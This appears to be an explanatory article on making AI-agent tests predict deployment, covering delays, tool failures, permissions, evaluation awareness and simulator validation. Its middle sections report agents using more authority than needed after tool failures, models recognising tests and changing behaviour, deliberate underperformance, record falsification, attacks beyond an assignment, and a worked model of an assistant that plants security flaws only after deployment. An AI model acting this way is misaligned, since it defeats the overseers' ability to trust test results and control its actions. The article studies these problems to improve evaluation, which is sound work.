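For every *i*, the score compares the true state *y*ᵢ with ŷ at φ(*t*ᵢ), the most recent answer available at time *t*ᵢ, however old the frame it was based on. If the video has 30 frames a second, a program that needs 200 milliseconds per frame is always at least six frames behind.

With this score, the accuracy of a standard object detector fell from 38.0 to 6.2 out of 100. Predicting where objects would move and choosing which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of processors raised it only to 20.3, so more than half of the loss remained. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended this kind of scoring to three-dimensional detection.

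For an agent that reads the state at time *t* and acts after a delay *d*, the same principle means judging the action against the state at *t* + *d*. Suppose the shop's agent reads that a parcel is lost and decides to issue a refund. If 1% of lost parcels turn up each hour, a 40-second delay makes the refund wrong about once in 9,000 cases, which the shop can ignore. If the refund waits 24 hours for a manager's approval, the parcel will have turned up in 21% of cases, so the agent needs to check the tracking page again before it pays. A test in which approval arrives instantly cannot show whether the agent makes this second check.

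### What happens when time passes

Some Gaia2 tasks, set on a simulated phone, have deadlines. In one, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The benchmark's developers ran these tasks once with the clock running while the model wrote its answers, and once with those answers treated as instant.

| Model | Success with the clock running | Success with instant answers |
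|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

A test that stopped the clock would have ranked GPT-5 first, although with its real delays it completed none of the tasks with deadlines. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low to high reduced its success on these tasks from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0%, but increased its success on tasks that only required a long series of actions from 32% to 53% to 69%. Models released after these 2025 ones may be faster, but the result shows that stopping the clock can reverse a ranking.

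Measured delays depend on the provider's servers as well as the model. Gaia2 pauses its simulated clock during outages, then moves it forward by the time a response should have taken. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring time by the number of tokens the model writes. Its three games advance after a fixed number of tokens. Cutting that number from 32,000 to 4,000 lowered the average score of an agent that plans at length from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the best possible. An agent that answered briefly scored the same at every speed, but did badly when the games became more complicated.

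A token clock makes a test easy to repeat because the result doesn't depend on the hardware. But it leaves out queues, network delays and slow tools, which may matter most for an agent that mainly looks things up. Wen and colleagues also warn against using it to compare models, because models divide text into tokens differently.

An agent trained in a simulator that pauses while it thinks can also perform badly when time keeps passing. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model to play Frogger and Snake in games that paused until it responded. When the games kept running at the highest speed tested, with only 50 tokens between updates, the model lost at least 97% of its reward. In the Snake tasks used for training, it scored 0.02 at that speed, while a version trained with time passing, at gradually increasing speeds, scored 0.85. Part of the improvement came from showing the agent new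 events while it was still thinking, since otherwise it acted on out-of-date information. The tester therefore has to deliver updates as the deployed product would. If the deployed refund agent sees a customer's second message only after answering the first, the test should not deliver that message sooner.

### Calls that fail

Suppose a refund takes six tool calls and each fails 2% of the time, independently of the others. All six calls then work in 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, of runs. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with tools that never fail, and cannot recover from any failure, it succeeds in production 0.9 × 0.886, or about 80%, of the time. If it recovers in half of the runs where a call fails, its success rate is about 85%.

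Real failures also tend to happen at the same time. If the payment system is down for everyone 2% of the time, all six calls fail together, 98% of runs are unaffected, and the success rate is about 88% even without any recovery. A tester who knows only the average failure rate per call cannot work out the effect on the agent, because that average is the same whether failures are independent or simultaneous. In a coding session with 200 calls and independent failures at the same rate, fewer than 2% of runs would be unaffected, and the result would depend almost entirely on how well the agent recovers.

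Gaia2 has a version of its tasks with random tool failures, changed tool definitions and irrelevant events such as spam. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort succeeded on 35% of these, compared with an average of 48% across the five ordinary groups of tasks. This version reuses only a fifth of the ordinary tasks, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the difference.

Retrying a failed call is often the right response, but it can do harm if the first call took effect. Suppose the shop pays 9,500 refunds of $40 a month, 2% of the payment calls time out, and in half of those the money has already moved. An agent that always retries would make 95 double payments, costing $3,800. That is over three-quarters as much as agent A's wrong decisions cost in the first comparison of refund agents ($4,950). The usual safeguard is to give each refund a unique number so the payment system recognises a repeated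 request. If the mock system never times out, testers can't find out whether the agent reuses the number or makes up a new one for each attempt.

### Credentials that are too broad or too narrow

Test accounts often have more authority than the agent will have in deployment, because one account that can do everything is simpler to set up. Tests run with such an account overstate what the agent can finish alone. Suppose 15% of a shop's refund requests are above the limit that the agent may approve. If the agent handles 90% of requests correctly with an unlimited test account, and large refunds are no harder than small ones, then in production it will complete only 76.5% without a manager's approval.

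A sealed sandbox causes the opposite error, because it hides harms that an agent could cause with real permissions. An agent that can see only one invented customer cannot reveal another customer's address. A thousand runs without a leak therefore provide no evidence about leaks in production, where the agent may have access to every order.

Matching the list of tools is only the first step towards realistic permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's authority at five levels:

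- which tools it can see;
- whether the current step requires the tool it has chosen;
- the details of the call, such as the order, the recipient and the amount;
- how much data comes back, with sensitive fields removed;
- how much authority it can pass on to another agent.

The shop's test and production accounts might both allow order lookups, while only the test account returns the customer's full card number. The agent might then confirm the customer's identity with that number in every test but be unable to do so once deployed.

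A realistic test also needs tool calls that the system denies. If a refund is denied, the agent should tell the customer or pass the case to someone with more authority. It should not report the refund as done or look for another way to make it. Tests can easily miss expired credentials because simulated conversations are short. If a login lasts an hour and each test takes two minutes, the login never expires during a test, but a real customer may take more than an hour to reply.

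### How failures lead agents to use more authority

Failed calls can also change which permissions an agent uses. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios in which any of six tools could do the job, three with limited authority and three with more. They made the limited tools fail temporarily for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. They counted it as an error if an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

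GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to a more powerful tool after trying one limited tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Its overall error rate was therefore about 10%, but would have been below 1% if the test had counted only its first choice. Six of the 11 models had error rates above 30%, and Qwen3-8B's was 64.9%.

The researchers caused the failures on purpose, so these rates do not predict what will happen in deployment, but they show that a test with perfectly reliable tools can miss most of an agent's unnecessary use of authority. Prompt instructions gave only limited protection once tools began to fail. Williams and colleagues kept the original failures in their simulated coding sessions, partly because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

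### Does the model refuse, or does the system?

Some benchmarks test whether a model itself follows confidentiality rules. In CRMArena-Pro, users ask for other customers' personal details, internal company figures or confidential procedures, and the agent should refuse. In the business-to-business version, Huang and colleagues found that nine models with ordinary instructions refused between 0% and 2.9% of these requests, and they then added an explicit instruction to decline them.

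| Model, answering single requests | Refusals, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% → 62.9% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% → 34.2% | 12.2% → 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% → 24.2% | 38.8% → 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% → 1.7% | 20.6% → 22.5% |

The instruction worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate reached only 47.9%. With the instruction, seven of the nine models also completed fewer ordinary tasks in these conversations.

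These figures measure what a model does when it can read everything, which is different from how often data would leak from a company with proper access controls. If the model refuses a share *f* of improper requests and the system blocks a share *b* of the rest, the share that succeeds is

(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*).

Gemini refused 24.2% of improper requests, so about 76% would succeed if the system blocked none. If the system blocked 99% of the requests that got past the model, fewer than 1% of all improper requests would succeed, and a test with unlimited access would overstate the leak rate about a hundredfold. The benchmark's result is most relevant to companies that rely on the prompt for protection.

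*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that prompt instructions are not access controls, because people can induce agents to ignore them. The paper describes a system that gives an agent tools according to its role and blocks calls outside that role before they reach the tool, even when the user insists. Its developers tested the system on only 13 tasks of their own.

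Other tests ask the model to work out what a person's permissions allow. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) uses databases in which each role may read only certain tables and columns, so a program can check the answers. It also draws on OrgAccess, a benchmark with invented employees and permissions, where the model must grant full access, partial access or none. GPT-4.1's F1 score, which is 1 when every decision is right, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 across the three decisions when one permission applied. When five applied at once, it fell to about 0.26, no better than guessing among three answers. The low score may partly reflect errors in the answer key, since a smaller language model drafted the cases before people reviewed them. But even the single-permission results are too poor for a company to let such a model control access to its data.

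A tester also needs to count the legitimate actions that the rules block. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, the burden on users and added latency along with the share of attacks prevented. If the shop's rules stop every improper refund but also send a third of the proper ones to a manager, a test that reports only prevented attacks will show a perfect result.

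### Making the test behave more like production

The shop can make its simulated tools reproduce the delays and errors it has measured instead of answering at once. For each tool, it records how long calls take, how often they fail, which error they return, and whether the action had already taken effect. Drawing each call separately from these records would scatter failures that happened together, so the shop should replay whole stretches of the log, such as an hour that includes an outage. Streaming tests for self-driving cars can also assign a running time to each part of a program, which lets testers simulate hardware that doesn't exist yet. The shop could similarly double the simulated payment system's response time to see whether that would cause more double refunds.

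The shop can give the test account the same role as the production account and then check that their permissions match. It lists calls that the role should allow and calls it should deny, including a refund just below the limit and one just above it. It then runs these calls against the test system and compares the results with the production rules. The check should also cover the returned data, so that a field hidden in production is hidden in the test too. The shop should repeat the check whenever someone changes the production role, since test accounts easily fall out of date.

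A shadow run is the closest a test can get to deployment without letting the agent act. The new agent receives live requests and reads live records while the current agent serves the customer. When the new agent tries to change something, the system logs the attempt and blocks it. The system can also run the attempted call through the real permission check to show whether production would have allowed it. The records, access limits and read delays are then all real.

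A shadow run becomes less realistic once the agent's first change is blocked. If the agent issues a refund and then looks up the order, the live record still shows no refund, and the agent may try again. Someone has to simulate the missing change or stop the run at that point. As in a historical replay, a question that only the new agent asks gets no reply. Payment failures never occur, because no payment takes place.

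A shadow run can do harm even when changes are blocked. An agent that puts a customer's address into a web search has disclosed it, even though the search doesn't change any records. The shop therefore needs to block or inspect outgoing requests as well as changes to its own records. It also needs to monitor the load on its systems, because the shadow agent's reads can slow down the agent serving customers.

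## Agents that recognise they are being tested

Simulated customers, invented records and instant replies can change a test result even if the agent treats everything as real. They can also reveal that the situation is staged, and the agent may then act differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

In the refund shop's test, a customer named Jane Sample might have only one order and a claim for $100.01 when the agent's limit is $100. A real shop could see any of these, but rarely all at once. OpenAI has listed similar clues, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026): inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models detect these clues more easily, so one generation may recognise a test that the previous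 one did not. Installed software can also be a clue, as when a coding agent saw from the version of jq that somebody had already fixed the bug it was working on.

Adding detail to a simulation doesn't always keep an agent from recognising it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. A long order history won't disguise a test if the customer's file also contains a memo about shutting the agent down.

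### Recognising, saying and acting

A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, yet never mention it unprompted. It may also mention the test without changing its behaviour. News reports often treat recognising a test, mentioning it and changing behaviour as the same thing. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for recognising a test and adjusting its responses, which leaves unclear how often it recognised a test without adjusting them.

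Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, separately measured whether six open models recognised a test and whether they said so. They compared each model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. The difference gave them a direction in that activity, which they used to distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer of every model, it ranked a random conversation and test question correctly more than 70% of the time (guessing gives 50%). But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies would. Strengthening the signal made several models talk about tests more, but the study did not measure whether they also behaved differently.

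Some of this apparent recognition may be sensitivity to prompt format. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for format, the best open model's score on the same scale fell to 62%, and two models that had done better than chance dropped to about 50%.

Unspoken awareness also appears in commercial models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in behavioural tests, internal activity alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns, the text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Someone who read only the text would have found about one in seven of the turns that showed signs of awareness.

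Suppose an agent takes a share *s*_test of test cases and a share *s*_real of real cases to be tests. Let its error rate be *e*_yes when it believes it faces a test and *e*_no when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

error rate in the test − error rate in deployment = (*s*_test − *s*_real) × (*e*_yes − *e*_no).

If the shop's agent wrongly approves 2% of ineligible requests when it suspects a test and 20% otherwise, its error rate depends on how often it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 80% of test requests and 5% of real requests, it wrongly approves 5.6% of ineligible requests in testing and 19.1% in deployment. The shop would then underestimate its costs by $2,700 a month if it relied on the test result. The two rates are equal if the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test equally often in both settings.

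### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three sets of GPT-5.2 runs: real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and conventional tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), coding, mathematics and question answering. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete run and classified it as real or a test. Other monitors searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

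| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2 achieved its near-perfect score when it was asked to identify tests and could see the whole run, so the score doesn't show that the model doing the task had reached the same conclusion.

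For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests. Even if GPT-5.2 acted on everything the detector could detect, recognition would distort a replay less than a tenth as much as it would distort a conventional test.

The oversight measure counts reasoning that never mentions a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives the example of a model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying. Such a model could behave well in tests and monitored use, then misbehave wherever it believes nobody is watching. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62–76% of runs, far more often than it mentioned an alignment test.

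Reasoning about oversight does not by itself indicate misbehaviour. OpenAI tested an earlier model, o3, late in its capabilities training and again at release. In a test of whether it would falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the fall in the first test meant that the model's motives had improved or only that it had stopped writing this reasoning down.

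### Does recognition change behaviour?

The simplest way to measure the effect is to add a cue that the agent is being tested and change nothing else. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an obvious way to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint as much as to being told it was a test.

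A model's guess about what a test measures can affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested. Infobae describes a November 2026 study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and runs that invite the wrong guess may also be harder. Still, the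 result shows that recognising a test can make an agent look less safe than it is.

Other experiments alter the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Suppressing the internal signal of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview also increased misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, though AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the effect as modest.

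The effect of telling models that they may be monitored varies widely between models. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study of ten models that had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of 5 percentage points for the least affected model and 50 for the most affected. A tester therefore cannot use an estimate from one model for another.

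### Testing as a game

If an agent chooses its behaviour partly to pass the test, its past results can no longer be treated as random samples. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that testers should then analyse the test as a game between evaluator and agent. This applies even to agents without desires or understanding, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

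In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it plans to use 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it wants to put security flaws into the code it writes after deployment. The company will deploy it only if no test reveals a deliberate flaw. How much a clean record proves depends on how the assistant behaves.

If a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not it recognises a test, its probability of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A clean record then puts the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000.

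A strategic assistant that can always identify a test behaves well in all 1,000 tests and plants flaws afterwards. Good behaviour in the tests therefore leaves the chance that the company's assistant is misaligned at 50%, however many tests the company runs.

**No recognition.** Now the assistant must use the same probability *p* of planting a flaw everywhere. Suppose it values each flaw in deployment at 1 and everything else at 0. It maximises

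(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 *p*,

the chance of passing times the number of flaws if it passes. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and plants about ten flaws if it does. A clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%, but the threat of detection has kept the assistant honest in 99.9% of its work. The answer is sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If the assistant values a deployed task without a flaw at even a thousandth of one with a flaw, its best choice is never to plant any.

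**Partial recognition.** Suppose 5% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, and the rest look just like tests. The assistant does best by planting flaws only in that 5%, so it passes every test and then plants 500 flaws. Running more tests would not help. With these payoffs, the same happens whenever such signs appear in more than one real task in 1,001. The company is better off if the signs are in the tests instead. A task without one then probably looks real, so the assistant may plant a flaw there, and the company can catch it if the task is a test.

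A tester who removes giveaways from the tests must also look for features that appear only in deployment. GPT-5.2's detector labelled about 95% of real conversations as real, but gave that label to at most 1.1% of conventional test runs. If a strategic agent could tell tests from deployment this well while working, testing it would reveal almost nothing. OpenAI's measurements give no evidence that GPT-5.2 had strategic aims.

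Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn against reading their numbers as forecasts. The models also assume that the evaluator recognises every harmful act and that a single one proves misalignment. In practice, even a well-meaning assistant makes mistakes, and some deliberate flaws would look like honest mistakes.

### How serious the problem is

Many models have shown little change in behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often with the benchmark line as without it, and peralice thought Fable 5.2 was the first model whose cheating clearly changed in response. But an agent may respond little to an added cue because it had already recognised the test. If it already recognises 95% of tests, an extra line can affect only the remaining 5%, even if its behaviour depends entirely on what it believes. Awareness of being tested is also increasing. Anthropic reports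 significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Recognition is mostly harmless in tests of what an agent can do. An agent that writes a working program has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Williams and colleagues' monitor found no mention of alignment tests in GPT-5.2's coding and mathematics runs, although the detector identified nearly all of them as tests. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model may underperform on purpose if it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences, as o3 sometimes did. A test can show that the refund shop's agent is able to apply the returns policy, but this does not establish that it will do so with real customers.

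Realistic contexts remove many cues that reveal a test, as the replayed chats show, but they remove fewer when a program also has to invent the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra's better result therefore isn't explained by the awareness it expressed, but it could still have recognised tests without mentioning them.

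### When recognition cannot be ruled out

Good behaviour in a test that the agent probably recognised is weak evidence about deployment, and several evaluators have treated it that way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model at all for this reason.

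In a test that planted an opportunity to cheat on very hard security problems, GPT-5.6 Sol took the opportunity in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra probably recognised the test, since it reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI replies in part that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from recognising the planted opportunity. OpenAI also separately counts the runs in which reasoning about grading seems to have affected the model's action and undermined the result. That figure is more relevant, but it depends on how a monitor interprets the model's written reasoning and cannot establish cause.

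Bad behaviour in a test is also harder to interpret when the agent suspects a simulation. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment, while often considering that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence about deployment. But a model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. The institute notes that in earlier incidents other models described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

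The refund shop could discard every run in which the agent mentions a test. If 1,000 runs contain no improper refund and half of them mention a test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. Even that bound assumes that the agent did not silently recognise the test in the other 500 runs, and in Claude Mythos Preview most of the clear signs of recognition were silent. To support the claim that the agent will never pay an improper large refund, the shop should therefore rely on a safeguard that works whatever the agent believes, such as a payment system that rejects any refund above the limit unless a manager has approved it.

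## Measuring whether a simulator predicts deployment results

A developer can look for missing delays, leaked outcomes and signs of a test one at a time, but a simulator may also have faults that nobody thought to look for. Comparing its results with real ones tests all the departures together. The evidence comes in four levels, from weak to strong:

1. The transcripts look real, so people or classifiers struggle to tell them from real conversations.
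2. The behaviour statistics match. Simulated users write messages of the right length, for example, and give up about as often as people do. Most of the User-Sim Index is evidence of this kind.
3. The simulator ranks agents in the same order as deployment does.
4. The simulator predicts rates correctly, such as the share of requests that an agent handles well.

According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), the ultimate measure of a simulated user is whether it predicts performance with real users. Only the last two levels measure this directly, and the third can hold without the fourth, as in this invented example:

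| Agent | Success in simulation | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 78% |
| B | 87% | 72% |
| C | 80% | 65% |

The simulator ranks the three agents correctly and gets the differences between them right, but every score is 15 points too high. A shop can rely on it to pick the best agent. But if the shop requires 85% success before an agent replaces its staff, it would approve A and B, and both would fall below 85% in deployment.

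*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found a similar pattern in the example cases that agents can see while they work. In physical engineering, picking the attempt that scored best on those cases captured 71% of the possible gain over picking at random. But scores averaged 13 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones.

A simulator can rank agents correctly and still get the differences between their scores wrong. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) gives an example in which one simulator scores two agents at 0.05 and 0.80, and another scores them at 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the second agent higher, but the estimated gain from switching to it is 0.75 with the first simulator and 0.10 with the other.

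Rankings tend to hold despite simulator error because an error that affects every agent equally cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured this effect in simulated surveys, in which six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The errors in those comparisons were still large, averaging 16.6 points, compared with 19.9 points for single countries. Because simulators can share errors, agreement among several of them is weak evidence that they are right.

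### When realism and ranking come apart

A simulated user can rank agents correctly only if it reacts to whatever makes one agent better than another. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with four programs that imitate people clicking on search results. It measured how easily a classifier could tell their sessions from real ones, and how well their rankings of ten search systems agreed with a trusted ranking. Over 48 runs, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.09.

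On one set of search logs, two of the programs were about equally easy to detect. The classifier correctly ranked a random real session against a random simulated one about 91% of the time for the first program and 92% for the second. The first program's clicks depended on both a result's relevance and its position on the page, and it put 41 of the 45 pairs of search systems in the right order. The second program clicked according to position alone and got 24 pairs right, about as many as guessing would.

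How far down the page the simulated users clicked was a better predictor of whether they would rank systems correctly, but only on the larger of the two sets of logs. The search systems were artificial and the trusted ranking came from relevance judgments, so the study doesn't show how often a simulator's realism fails to predict whether it ranks conversational agents correctly.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* examines agents that build websites, games and documents. The researchers introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as telling it to favour one agent or approve broken work, and checked which measures of quality got worse. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, but none detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing these gaps.

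A simulator's statistics can match real ones for the wrong reason. One of the faults cut sessions short, so simulated users left before they had properly inspected the work. Some behaviour scores still rose, because simulated users without the fault talked for longer than real users, and shortening their sessions brought the average length and mix of actions closer to reality.

The same study ran six simulators on 351 real sessions and compared their rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that ranked the agents best got 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order and scored 79 out of 100 for matching behaviour. The simulator with the highest behaviour score, 87, got 26 pairs right. With only nine agents, the four-pair difference could be due to chance. But *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also reports that giving a simulated user a persona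 can make it behave more like people while moving the agent's results further from its results with real people.

### Nubank's comparison

Alcobaça and colleagues provide evidence at all four levels for one simulator. They compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four deployed versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. They had configured the simulator with a separate set of real conversations.

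Seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the latest version, without seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real conversations and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The match in length was much worse. The customer typically wrote 19 words in total in a real conversation and 111 in a simulated one. The median number of customer messages was three in production and six in simulation, where a quarter of the conversations reached the limit of eight.

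Five automatic graders checked every conversation for the ranking and the rates. The scores below are average failure rates, so lower is better, and a negative gap means the agent failed less often in simulation than in deployment.

| Version | Simulation | Production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.408 | −0.077 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.437 | +0.119 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.363 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.297 | +0.006 |

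The correlation between simulated and production scores is 0.74. The simulation correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but swapped versions 1 and 3. The swap means little because their simulated scores differ by only 0.007, well within sampling error. The more serious fault is that production scores rose by 0.045 from version 1 to version 3, an improvement too large to fit within the simulation's margin of error. More simulated conversations would probably not have revealed the improvement.

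The average simulated and real scores over the four versions differ by less than 0.01 because the large errors for versions 1 and 2 largely cancel. *Words or Deeds?* (2026), a study of how well language models predict users' decisions, found similar cancellations and recommends reporting accuracy separately for each agent.

The simulator did much better than a simpler one that Alcobaça and colleagues built by prompting GPT-5.6 with the same kinds of background information. The simpler simulator ranked version 4 worst, and its scores had a correlation of −0.09 with production.

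The simulator compares less favorably with a baseline that assumes nothing changes, which OpenAI also used in its checks after release. For versions 2 to 4, predicting that each version would match its predecessor's production score gives an average error of 0.056, compared with 0.050 for the simulator.

### What four versions can support

*DIAL* (2025), which compares simulated and real problem rates for chatbots, gives the usual test of a correlation *r* across *n* systems:

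*t* = *r* √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²)).

For Nubank, *r* = 0.74 and *n* = 4 give *t* = 1.56 and a p-value of 0.26. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about a quarter of the time. The ranking is also inconclusive. Of the 24 possible orderings of four versions, four get at least five of the six pairs right, so a random ordering would do at least as well as Nubank's simulator one time in six.

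Alcobaça and colleagues also resampled their conversations many times, and version 4 came out best in 97% of the simulated resamples, so simulating more conversations with these four versions would probably give the same winner. This doesn't show that the simulator would rank a fifth version correctly, because the sample size for that question is four, however many conversations there are. *DIAL* reports stronger evidence, a correlation of 0.83 across 14 chatbot configurations with a p-value of about 0.0002, though this result is for the best of several simulators.

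A high correlation may also depend on including some very bad agents, which are easy to rank. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates users of conversational search and ranks systems well when they differ clearly in quality. Among the six closest systems, it ranked 10 of the 15 pairs correctly on data from 2023 and 14 on data from 2024. A developer choosing between two similar agents should check how well the simulator ranks agents that are close in quality.

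Studies with many more comparisons can still be hard to interpret. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) had language models play Amazon customers in 67 past trials of marketing material. The simulation correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 70% of the trials, while always predicting "help" would have been right in 57%. Repeating the real trials would have reproduced the original direction only 69% of the time, because most effects were small and the measurements were noisy. They conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation can predict direction.

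*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar and Perelli, Amazon, 2026) reports 75–80% on 40 trials. Readers need the same baselines to judge that result.

### Live trials and rejected candidates

Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor that handles a wider range of card requests. In simulation, the last of five versions had the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff, 16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live trial, the new agent raised the self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers complete without asking for a person, by 4.90 percentage points. Its net promoter score, a measure of customer satisfaction, was 36.69 points higher.

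In a second trial, Nubank replaced the agent's GPT-5.2 model with Qwen3.5, an openly available model it had chosen by simulation. Self-service rose by another 8.82 points with no significant change in satisfaction.

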